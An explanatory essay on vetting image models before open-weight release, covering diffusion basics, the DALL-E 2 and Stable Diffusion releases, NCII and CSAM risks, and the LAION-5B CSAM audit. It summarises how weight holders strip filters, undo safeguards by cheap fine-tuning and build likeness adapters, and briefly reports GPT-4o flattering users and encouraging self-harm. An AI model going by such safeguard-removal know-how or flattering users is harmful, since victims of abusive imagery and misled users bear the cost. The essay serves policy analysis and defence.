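# Vetting AI models before open release, and how it could work for image models

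## What open release and vetting mean for an image model

An image model is a computer program that produces pictures from a written description, another picture, or both. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and FLUX are well-known examples. Some developers keep the model on their own servers and let people use it through a website or an app. Others publish the model itself as a file that anyone may download and run. Vetting means checking a model before it is published, and the results can delay, change or stop the release. People argue about vetting because nobody can take back a published model. With image models, they argue mostly about non-consensual sexual images of real people and child sexual abuse imagery.

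### From noise to a picture

Most image models in wide use are diffusion models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes two processes. The first adds random noise to a real picture a little at a time until only noise remains. The second, which a neural network has to learn, turns noise back into a picture. During training, the network receives pictures with varying amounts of noise and estimates the noise in each. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate what to remove, subtracts part of that estimate and repeats. Rough shapes appear first and fine detail later.

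A written request, called a prompt, steers the process. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) uses the example of a corgi in an astronaut suit. A second network, the text encoder, converts the words into numbers, and the denoising network takes those numbers as an extra input at each step, so that the final image shows a corgi in an astronaut suit.

Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced the compression because diffusion on full-size pictures was so expensive: training one of the strongest models could take 150 to 1,000 days of work on a single graphics chip. They first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that shrinks a picture to a compact code and expands the code again. The diffusion then happens on the codes. The quantity that training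 makes as small as possible is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the compressed picture after $t$ steps of noise, $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $y$ is the caption, $\tau_\theta(y)$ is the caption in numerical form, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise. Nothing in the formula depends on what the pictures show, so what a model can draw comes largely from the pictures and captions in its training set. This is one reason people so often focus on the data when they argue about safety. Newer models such as FLUX.1 use a transformer instead of the older U-Net design, but *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) describes FLUX.1 as also starting from pure noise.

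Text-to-image generation makes a picture from words alone, while image-to-image generation changes a picture that the user supplies. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Black Forest Labs that does both. The model approximates a probability distribution $p(x \mid y, c)$, where $x$ is the new picture, $c$ the instruction and $y$ an optional input picture. With no $y$, the task is ordinary text-to-image. In one demonstration, the model edits a photograph of a woman with something over her face. Following successive instructions, it removes the object, puts her on a street in Freiburg and adds snow. She stays recognisably the same person throughout. Illustrators and advertisers want that consistency, but it would also make an abusive edit of a stranger's photograph convincing.

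### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

The $\theta$ in the formula stands for the model's weights, the numbers set during training. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) examined image models with between 860 million and 12 billion weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever the licence says about use. Users can reach a hosted model only through the developer's service.

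Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as one illustrator's drawings. The usual shortcut is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and stores a compact set of changes in a separate file, called an adapter, that the user loads with the model. An adapter can enable a model to reproduce a painting style or the face of a particular woman. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found that 20 images and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer can be enough to make an adapter. People trade adapters on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face, mostly separately from the models they modify.

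### What a holder of the weights can do

With a hosted model, every request passes through the developer's servers. The developer can screen the prompt, inspect the picture before the user sees it, keep a log, close an account, and quickly replace the model with a safer one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to these controls once the weights are public.

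A filter that screens prompts or finished pictures runs as a separate program from the model, so a user with the weights can leave it out. Safeguards built into the weights are harder to remove, but fine-tuning undoes them. Casper and colleagues report that the best defences withstand several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when tested by people other than their inventors. Breaking even a model that withstood thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars. Most of this evidence comes from language models, so the figures may not apply exactly to image models.

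The holder can also pass on copies, altered or not, and the developer can't directly observe any of it. According to Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, the developer is left with indirect evidence from download counts, uploaders' descriptions, and watermarks in pictures that happen to surface. Uploaders can falsify the descriptions, and the developer loses track of a model when it moves to a private forum.

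A developer can withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall one whose weights it has released. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A hosting site can delete its copy. This deters casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but a determined person can find the file elsewhere or may already have it. Hardly anyone disputes that open release is irreversible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) called it that in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)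 describes the spread of risk from released weights in the same terms.

Researchers and small firms value the same freedoms that help an abuser. They can study the model directly, adapt it for their own purposes and keep private data on their own machines.

### Levels of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the ways developers can release a model into six levels and places each system by how its developer first released it. Its image examples mostly date from 2022. It lists no image model at the fully open end, so the last two rows use later or closer-fitting examples.

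| Level | What outsiders can do | Image model |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Look at samples that the developer chooses to show | Imagen (Google) |
| Gradual or staged | Use a limited form first, with wider access to follow | Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days into the hosted stage |
| Hosted | Send prompts through the developer's own interface | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Send requests from their own software, and sometimes fine-tune on the developer's servers | DALL-E 2, seven months after a hosted start |
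| Downloadable | Run, alter and copy the weights | FLUX.1 [dev] |
| Fully open | All of that, with the training data and code as well | The 2021 latent diffusion models, the nearest case: public code and weights, standard research datasets |

The step from API to downloadable access is especially large because a developer can close an API but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Solaiman writes that developers can also add gating, which limits access to selected users, to hosted, API or downloadable models. She considers it unreliable for downloads because one approved user can send the file to anyone.

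### Why two kinds of sexual imagery dominate

Mai and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, define non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as intimate imagery of a real, identifiable adult that someone produces or shares without that adult's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is material that depicts the sexual abuse of a person under eighteen. A child can never consent to it, and under some legal definitions the child need not be real, so a wholly synthetic picture can qualify.

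CSAM and NCII pose different problems for a developer. A reviewer can often recognise CSAM from an image's content and the apparent age of the person in it, but recognising NCII requires knowing who the adult is and whether they consented. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that the abilities a model needs to produce consensual and abusive sexual content are identical or very similar. A developer therefore cannot train a model to lose only the ability to make non-consensual content. They have to weaken its ability to depict nudity or real faces, which also prevents some legitimate uses.

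Editing makes this worse. Three of the four techniques that Mai and colleagues list start from an existing image of a real person: face swaps, style transfer, and inpainting, which fills a selected region with new content. The fourth, full synthesis, can work without a real subject. Inpainting is a standard feature of photo-editing software, and the same operation can remove clothes.

These abuses dominate concerns about image models because the output is itself the harm. Someone who gets dangerous instructions from a language model still has to act on them, whereas Mai and colleagues regard generating a new abusive image as revictimisation in itself. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM, and that such material is increasing sharply. Testers normally find out whether a model can do something by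 trying to make it happen, but Suriyakumar and colleagues note that attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the tester's purpose.

### Where a check can act

There are five points at which somebody can check an image model or hold it back.

1. Training data. The developer can remove illegal or sexual pictures before the model ever sees them. Casper and colleagues think this stage matters a great deal, since models acquire most of their core knowledge here and later removal is difficult. It does not settle everything, because a model can combine things that it learned separately.
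2. Training. The developer can train the model against particular outputs. Batifol and colleagues report that they used classifier-based filtering and adversarial training to keep FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] from generating NCII and CSAM.
3. The finished checkpoint, meaning the saved version that the developer intends to publish. Red-teamers, who try deliberately to get forbidden output, can work on it. For an open release they should also fine-tune it first, as an abuser would. As of March 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.
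4. The terms and manner of release. A developer can attach a licence, ask for names before a download, or begin with hosted access and watch what people do. Stable Diffusion came with a licence that restricts use, though Solaiman notes that such terms are hard to enforce when nobody can observe the use.
5. The platforms that host copies. Hugging Face or Civitai can screen uploads and delete offending ones. This is the main place to catch an adapter that a stranger made months after the original release.

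Platform screening comes too late to vet the base model, though it can still vet an adapter before others download it. Mai and colleagues describe a case that checks on individual files miss. An ordinary inpainting model and an adapter for one person's likeness can work together as an abuse generator, though neither is one on its own.

### Three different demands

People who want more caution before open release ask for at least three things, and they do not always say which.

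Some people want developers not to build the ability at all. For an image model, that means choosing the data and training so that the model has little of the ability even if an abuser removes its filters. The demand applies equally to hosted models. Its weakness is that outsiders can restore the ability by fine-tuning the model. It also limits artists and others with lawful uses for nudity.

Others accept that a laboratory may build a model with a given ability but want it to keep the weights private. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper on advanced AI, says it would be irresponsible to release the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. The developer can still study such a model or offer it under supervision. This raises Solaiman's worry that closed systems concentrate power in the few organisations that can afford to build them.

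The third demand is to publish only after vetting. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for a similar kind of selective openness, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says developers should evaluate risks before any open release, with extra tests for what fine-tuning could do. The demand doesn't specify what counts as failing. One possible criterion is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. The safety report warns that a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one.

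Much of the public argument shifts between these positions. Saying that open weights help science is a good reply to someone who wants all weights kept private. It doesn't answer a request to leave pornography out of the training data, because a lab can meet that request and still publish the weights. Some people combine these views. Kamachee and colleagues, for example, call open weights a key driver of AI-generated NCII and CSAM, but they deny that this makes open-weight models harmful on balance, and they argue that developers could reduce the abuse substantially without any ban on powerful open models.

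## DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the call to hold back or vet

OpenAI first held back a model in 2019, the text generator GPT-2. In February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) quoted the reason: "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Outside partners tested the model during this period. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Another team showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse.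 The delay also depended on other groups not releasing their own versions. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and as far as it knew, none had published a full-size model. It concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible".

### How OpenAI guarded DALL-E 2

OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the successor to DALL-E, was a hosted text-to-image model. In February 2022 the company invited 23 outside researchers to red-team it, and one of their main suggestions was to admit only trusted users at first. OpenAI published its paper on 13 April and began with about 400 people, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). By 18 May, users had made more than 3 million images. OpenAI announced in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) that it had improved its text filters and would admit up to 1,000 new users a week.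 A wider beta followed in July, and by late September people no longer had to wait for access.

OpenAI built one safeguard into the model itself by filtering its training data. It trained classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, to find sexual and violent images among the hundreds of millions in the training set, and removed whatever they flagged. It accepted many false alarms so that it would miss very little, because a developer can add data later but has trouble removing what a model has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless. To measure the effect, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit material when asked for it, but it also drew chief executives almost exclusively as men. The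 filters had removed more pictures of women than of men. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions, compared with 6% for "man".

OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the remaining pictures more influence on training than others. A further classifier estimated the probability $p$ that a given picture came from the unfiltered dataset and not the filtered one. Training then multiplied that picture's contribution to the loss by

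$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A picture of a kind the filters had made scarce might have $p = 0.8$ and so count four times. With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" returned to within about 1% of their original values.

The other safeguards worked outside the model. OpenAI refused prompts that asked for explicit content or named famous people, checked the finished images, and suspended users who kept trying. Its overview page, *DALL·E 2*, also mentions techniques to prevent photorealistic images of real people's faces. The safeguards seem to have worked. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three MIT researchers who published an essay on the episode in November 2022, knew of no clear case in which a user had got particularly offensive content out of DALL-E 2. Part of their evidence came from anecdotes by Reddit users who had tried and failed to make pornography and often lost their accounts.

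Apart from the data filtering, nearly all of these measures require the developer to control the server. OpenAI still takes this approach with ChatGPT Images 2.0, a newer hosted model, for which it describes separate checks on the request, any picture the user uploads, and the resulting image.

### The gate that Stability AI planned, and the leak

Stable Diffusion came from Stability AI, a London start-up, working with a research group at LMU Munich, the company Runway, and the research communities EleutherAI and LAION. More than 10,000 testers first used it through a Discord server, making 1.7 million images a day. On 10 August 2022, Stability AI announced that it would give the model to about 1,000 researchers, ActuIA reports. Applicants for the weights had to submit academic credentials, according to CDM. The model needed less than 10 gigabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card, so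 anyone with such a card and the weights could run it at home.

Someone leaked Stable Diffusion's weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, before the public release, and users there made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the episode to 17 August, though accounts of the exact day differ. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, called the leak "unfortunate", according to a news report that Mind Matters (2022) reprinted. On 22 August, just over four months after OpenAI's paper, the company published the weights for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, struck by the contrast with DALL-E 2, wrote that "They released the whole thing" (*Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, 2022).

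The leak probably mattered less than it might seem. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, which began the researcher-only stage, had already promised a public release "soon", so the leak ended a temporary restriction some days early.

After 22 August, the company relied on a licence and a filter. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the licence made users responsible for ethical and legal use. The filter, called the Safety Classifier, was on by default, but users could adjust it or turn it off. Stability AI said it was meant to remove outputs "that may not be desired by the model user". Such a filter can spare users an unpleasant surprise, but it does not protect a woman from a former partner who wants the image it would block.

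Reddit soon banned several communities devoted to AI-generated pornography, citing its rule against non-consensual intimate media. On 22 September, Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from California, wrote to the US national security adviser and the White House science office, asking them to restrict access to open-source generative models. Ryan Khurana, chief of staff at the generative AI company WOMBO.ai, replied to her in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). Mostaque argued that fake images were going to multiply anyway and that people would learn to assume a picture might be generated, the Taipei Times (2022) reported. That assumption may well help a politician shown in a faked photograph, but it helps much less with intimate images, which can humiliate the person shown even when every viewer knows they are fake.

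### The argument for restraint

Casper, Christoffersen and Yew posted their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers are worried about advanced AI. They saw the path from DALL-E 2 to Stable Diffusion as a pattern that could repeat with more dangerous systems. Their argument has roughly five premises.

1. Text-to-image models make intimate deepfakes far easier to produce. Photoshop takes skill and time, and older deepfake methods needed many pictures of the victim. With Stable Diffusion, a user can redraw part of a real photograph or apply DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that needs as few as three to five pictures of a person.
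2. OpenAI largely succeeded in preventing such abuse of DALL-E 2 itself.
3. By publishing the model, OpenAI nevertheless helped others to build similar ones. Its paper described many details of the method. Even without details, a proof that something works makes a copy easier to fund.
4. People who build a copy do not have to adopt the original developer's safeguards. Stability AI never had to accept OpenAI's terms of use, and neither does anyone who runs Stable Diffusion.
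5. Delay is valuable even if copies are bound to appear eventually, because lawmakers and safety researchers get more time.

They conclude that researchers should cut back their work on risky capabilities or, failing that, vet models more thoroughly before release. They make an exception where progress is inevitable within some period and the only choice is between a less and a more dangerous model.

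The first premise was open to doubt in 2022. One commenter on the forum had spent a week with Stable Diffusion and found photorealistic deepfakes very time-consuming to make, perhaps more so than with Photoshop. An author replied that the main concern was inpainting, DreamBooth and future improvements, rather than simple interfaces. Later developments supported that answer. Hawkins and colleagues found that by 2025 people could make an adapter of a particular person at home in minutes. *Video Deepfake Abuse*, which Casper co-wrote, describes the same pattern in video, where a few open-weight models have become the dominant tools for photorealistic non-consensual material. The 2022 essay had raised the question of what would happen once a video generator was released and copied.

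A harder problem is that the third and fourth premises support holding back much better than they support vetting, and the essay recommends both without clearly separating them. DALL-E 2 had already been through filtering, red-teaming and a staged release, and by the essay's own account it still led to Stable Diffusion. More checks at OpenAI would not have changed what Stability AI did. Vetting could have made a difference at Stability AI, which was about to publish weights, but a developer that wants to avoid giving others a proof of concept has to keep quiet about the model or not build it.

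The three authors are also a little unfair to OpenAI when they complain that its risk report contained only a cursory mention of copies. Vox quotes a passage in which OpenAI warned that merely demonstrating the technology could lead others to invest more in it. So the company had thought of the problem, though that could make its decision to publish either better or worse.

The essay applies the same reasoning to companies that want to be first to build very powerful AI so that they can manage it responsibly. If others can copy a breakthrough within months, being first gives a company little control, and racing only brings the danger sooner.

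### Three principles and three kinds of actor

Casper, Christoffersen and Yew want anyone who exposes an AI system to the public to meet three conditions. The first, scoping of function, means building a system for a narrow purpose and keeping it narrow. A developer might train on a smaller, curated dataset, or penalise outputs outside the purpose during training. If users can easily fine-tune a harmless model into a harmful one, the developer has not met this condition. In a shorter version for the Alignment Forum, Casper and colleagues add that developers should not build or release a general model if they cannot make restrictions on it work. Taken literally, that would rule out nearly every capable open-weight image model, since a determined user can undo even the best safeguards now known by fine-tuning.

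The second condition, on access, covers ordinary measures such as filtering prompts and choosing who may use a model, but also secrecy about how the model works. The paper argues that access is only as limited as the least restricted route to it. OpenAI made people apply to use DALL-E 2 but also published information that could help a rival build its own model. Secrecy may be an acceptable sacrifice for a company, but it is a far bigger demand on a university group, whose work consists of publishing methods.

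Finally, developers should set out all the benefits and downsides they can foresee, and argue that the benefits are greater. The paper applies this test to DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, finds no fundamental social benefit beyond entertainment, and concludes that both releases failed.

The essay also divides responsibility among originators, "copycatters" and distributors. Originators such as OpenAI are few and need a great deal of money and talent, so they are the easiest for a regulator to reach. The essay suggests the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, as the regulator. After Google's social network Buzz exposed users' frequent email contacts, the FTC obliged Google to run a privacy programme with regular independent audits. The essay acknowledges that this precedent has limits. The FTC usually acts after the harm, and it could accuse Google of deception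 because Google had made promises in its privacy policy. OpenAI and Stability AI made no comparable promises about what their models would do, and put the burden on users.

For copycatters, the essay suggests little beyond research into ways of detecting copied models, perhaps along the lines of YouTube's tool for finding copied videos. It adds that originators may not want to enforce their licences, because copies add to their fame. For distributors, chiefly social networks, it takes up the law professor Danielle Citron's proposals that victims be able to sue under a pseudonym and that courts be able to order platforms to remove or block images. Both remedies come after someone has made and shared the picture, so the essay also calls for rules that apply earlier.

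One difficulty with the scheme is that a company can belong to more than one group. Stability AI built a model, published it and sold access to it. The essay treats Hugging Face as a helper of copycatters, but Hugging Face also hosts models and distributes their weights.

### What the commenters objected to

The cost-benefit conclusion drew the most criticism. One reader wrote that someone in the 1910s could have dismissed film in the same words, as mere entertainment that was useful for propaganda. An author replied that film had obvious uses in education and communication even then, and asked what comparable uses image models would have. Another reader suggested clearer slides and scientific diagrams that would be quicker to draw. A second author liked the idea but thought that a model fine-tuned on figures from papers would serve this purpose with less risk. That reply is consistent with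 the principle of narrow scope, but it doesn't address a further comment, that broad technologies tend to be more dangerous and more valuable for the same reason.

One reader raised the example of cameras, which people use for voyeurism but which governments do not regulate to reduce sex crimes. The reader took no position on deepfakes and asked only that the decision rest on benefits and drawbacks. The reply largely agreed, and objected to a culture in which companies release such models without making any case at all. By this point, the argument was mainly for a duty to do the analysis, and much less for the original quick result.

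Another objection was that if OpenAI abstained, someone else would build the model, and that preventing this would take government bans and intrusion into the open internet. "We do not advocate for government bans", an author answered, pointing to tools that regulators already have. The authors also denied that the world would have looked much the same without DALL-E 2, and argued that coordination is easiest among the few originators, before a technology has spread. GPT-2 offers some support for their position, because Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington chose staged releases of their own. Stable Diffusion offers weaker support, because its makers could not agree among themselves. When Runway put version 1.5 on Hugging Face, a takedown request followed, and a user in the thread *🚩 Report : Legal issue(s)* later relayed word from Mostaque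 that it had been "reversed".

Several people preferred to regulate use. One reader compared image models with gene editing, where society allows research but restricts applications. The same reader argued that deepfake pornography was largely legal because legislators had left it so, and that they could criminalise both making and sharing it. Khurana argued that if someone uses a general-purpose tool to break the law, that person should be punished afterwards, unless the maker intended the tool for that purpose. He had a commercial interest, but many people without one would agree with him. The authors said they could accept regulated use, but they doubted that anyone yet had the technical means to enforce it and suggested delaying the most powerful successors until someone did. Enforcement is especially difficult with open weights, because a person who runs a model at home leaves no log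 with the developer, so police may have no evidence until the images surface.

The last objection was about the number of victims, and whether the essay was talking about 100 a year. An author replied with a 2019 study that had found about 15,000 deepfakes online, before image and video generation improved. The essay also cites an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic. Both figures describe the situation before Stable Diffusion existed, so they don't settle the question. Judging the release would require an estimate of its marginal risk, which nobody in the discussion had.

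### Whether Stable Diffusion was a copy

The essay calls Stable Diffusion a copycat of DALL-E 2, which implies that DALL-E 2 led to its creation. The dates fit this poorly, because Rombach and colleagues published their latent diffusion paper in December 2021, about four months before OpenAI's paper on DALL-E 2. The latent diffusion models could already make pictures from text. Rombach and colleagues wanted to reduce the computing power diffusion required so that more people could use it, and they offered trained models for others to reuse.

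Robin Rombach and his co-author Patrick Esser then led the work on Stable Diffusion. In the launch announcement, Stability AI described the model as building on latent diffusion, with added insights from Katherine Crowson's image models, DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen "and many others". The essay says that Stability AI confirmed DALL-E 2 as a principal source of inspiration, but the announcement lists it as one of several influences on a design based on latent diffusion.

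This removes most of the charge of copying, but not all of it. The third premise is partly about money, and on that point it could still be right. Stability AI trained the model over roughly the month before the August announcement, on a cluster of 4,000 specialised chips. DALL-E 2 had been attracting attention since April, which may have made that expense easier to justify. OpenAI had also shown the first DALL-E in January 2021, which may have encouraged the whole field. It is hard to say how much any of this sped things up. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some colleagues were keen to get DALL-E 2 out because they saw others catching up. That sounds more like several groups moving in parallel than one leader with imitators.

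If OpenAI had never announced DALL-E 2, the method behind Stable Diffusion would still have been public, and its inventors would still have been looking for computing power. Stability AI might have started some months later, or with less money. To prevent the model altogether, the Munich researchers would have had to hold back too. Their December 2021 paper was about making image generation more efficient, so a reviewer looking for dangerous capabilities could easily have let it through.

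Restraint by a single company could therefore bring a delay at best. Vetting at Stability AI could have changed the model file that people downloaded on 22 August and then fine-tuned for their own purposes. It could have started with the training data. OpenAI had removed sexual images from its dataset, whereas Stability AI trained mainly on LAION-Aesthetics, a set of images that a model had selected from the public LAION-5B collection for their beauty.

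## LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion 2: checking the training data

The non-profit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) published LAION-5B in 2022. It is an index of about 5.85 billion entries, each pairing a link to a picture on the public web with the text that accompanied it. LAION took the links from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and stored no pictures, so developers who use the index must download them from their original addresses. LAION wrote filters to remove illegal content before it published the index, but in December 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, showed that the filters had missed some.

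### How Thiel searched without looking

Thiel began investigating in September 2023, after another researcher told him that descriptions in a public dataset contained keywords suggesting abuse material, Fortune (2023) reported. Thiel could not open the links to check, because possessing such pictures is a crime. He and his colleagues viewed none of them, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

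LAION had already used a classifier to estimate how likely each picture was to be pornographic or otherwise unsafe. Thiel used these scores to choose which links to check, and submitted them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares pictures with known abuse images. PhotoDNA found 27 matches in the first segment he searched, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. He then searched for the nearest neighbours of those 27, using software that turns each picture into a list of numbers. Similar pictures get similar lists, so the software can find lookalikes without displaying them. This search returned 2,773 results. Thiel (2023) also describes using exact file matching and classifiers in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Outside organisations, chiefly the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, verified what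 they could.

Thiel found 3,226 suspected items of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them, 404 Media reported. He had examined about 32 million entries and thought the count was probably "a significant undercount", according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). Some of the images came from mainstream social networks and popular adult video sites.

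### Hash matching

PhotoDNA is an example of hash matching, which finds copies of pictures that somebody has already identified. It has four steps.

1. An analyst at a child-protection organisation confirms that a picture shows abuse, and software computes a short fingerprint of it, called a hash.
2. The organisation shares the hash with companies and researchers, but not the picture.
3. A developer computes hashes for its own pictures in the same way and compares them with the list.
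4. It removes any picture that matches and reports it.

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, identifies one exact file, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. A perceptual hash, such as PhotoDNA's, changes only slightly when somebody resizes or recompresses the picture, so the software also accepts near matches. Neither kind of hash can identify an abuse image that no analyst has seen before.

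LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report appeared, and used hash matching to clean them. LAION (2024) obtained about 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse imagery and gets it taken down. Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION had computed cryptographic hashes of the linked images in early 2023 for research on dataset tampering, so it could compare the lists without opening any links. The Canadian list gave 1,129 matches, the IWF's 18 and Thiel's 1,714. Some of these overlapped, and LAION removed 2,236 links in total, including the 1,008 that Thiel had reported.

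On 30 August 2024, LAION published the cleaned index, Re-LAION-5B, in two versions. For the first, it also removed any entry that had both suspicious keywords and an unsafe score above 0.95. This cut 65 million entries, about 29,000 times the number of links that had matched a hash. The second version drops nearly everything with a score above 0.45, which removes most pornography. Users have to state their affiliation before downloading either version.

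LAION goes too far when it calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims that the original dataset held many thousands of such links. The figure is an upper bound only on links to material the partner organisations knew about in July 2024, and many of those links were probably dead by then. LAION used exact hashes, so it would have missed resized copies of known pictures, as well as any unreported abuse. The true number could be larger, though nobody has shown that it is.

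### The models already trained on it

Cleaning the index did not change models such as Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had already trained on parts of LAION-5B. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel recommended deleting or cleaning datasets derived from LAION-5B and no longer offering older versions of Stable Diffusion for download. When Re-LAION-5B came out, he praised LAION's improvements, though with reservations, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway had removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face the day before, almost two years after the model's release.

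It is unclear how much the illegal pictures affected what these models learned. The index listed about a thousand of them among billions of pictures, and Stability AI used only part of it. Thiel's group thought the illegal pictures probably did affect what the models could produce, particularly where the same victim appeared repeatedly. Even if the pictures had no measurable effect, a developer would have to remove them, because possessing them is illegal and every copy harms the child again.

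The case is good evidence for open datasets. Thiel relied on public descriptions, links and scores. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done the same with DALL-E 2's training data, and most developers of open-weight models also keep their data private. LAION argues that anyone should be able to inspect a dataset and help correct it. Many people could have checked this one, but for over a year nobody did so systematically. LAION also complains, with some justification, that it heard of the findings from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. But developers had been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023), and 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders showed that they knew such material might be in their datasets.

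But openness also spread the flawed models. By the time of the audit, people had copied the index, trained models on it, published the weights and fine-tuned them. Stanford's researchers point out that no central authority holds the data behind an open dataset, which makes it hard to clean or withdraw. Developers could keep the benefit of openness with less of the harm by publishing the dataset for inspection some months before the weights. A list of links to abuse images would be useful to offenders, but LAION's experience suggests how to avoid giving them one. People who hold the old index can compare it with the new one and delete whatever is missing. Since tens of millions of harmless entries are missing too, the comparison doesn't reveal which links were illegal.

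### Classifiers, precision and recall

A classifier can find abuse images that are not on any list. Its developer trains it on pictures that people have labelled, and it learns which features go with abuse. It then gives each new picture a score, and the software flags every picture that scores above a threshold chosen by the operator. Trained reviewers look at the flagged pictures and report the illegal ones.

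Until recently, companies that made such classifiers published almost nothing about how well they worked. On 16 November, OpenAI (2026) released a free CSAM classifier with a model card, which describes how the model was built and tested. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main American reporting hotline, helped OpenAI train and test the classifier on material from past cases. The classifier also estimates whether a picture is AI-generated. Organisations must apply for access and be able to review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC.

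Two measures describe a classifier's errors:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{abusive images flagged}}{\text{all images flagged}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{abusive images flagged}}{\text{all abusive images}}$$

Low precision wastes reviewers' time and puts innocent users under suspicion, while abuse goes unnoticed when recall is low. Lowering the threshold generally raises recall and reduces precision.

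Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives examples of both precision and recall from early users. For precision, reviewers at fal, a company that hosts image models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. For recall, SafetyKit, a content-moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. OpenAI also estimated that on pictures its users upload, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as much abuse. If the existing tool flagged 1,000 pictures and 100 were abusive, its precision would be 10%. The new one would flag 520 and find the same 100, a precision of 19%.

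Recall varied widely between groups of children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images labelled as showing Black children and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups. A developer who cleaned a training set with this classifier would be more likely to leave in abuse images of Black children than of other children. Other classifiers may be no better, but their makers publish no comparable figures. Researchers at the University of Bristol found that existing detection tools often do worse for victims from underrepresented backgrounds and blamed a lack of variety in the training data, according to Safe Online, a fund for child-protection work. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) adds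 that OpenAI's classifier is also weaker on the youngest children, and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

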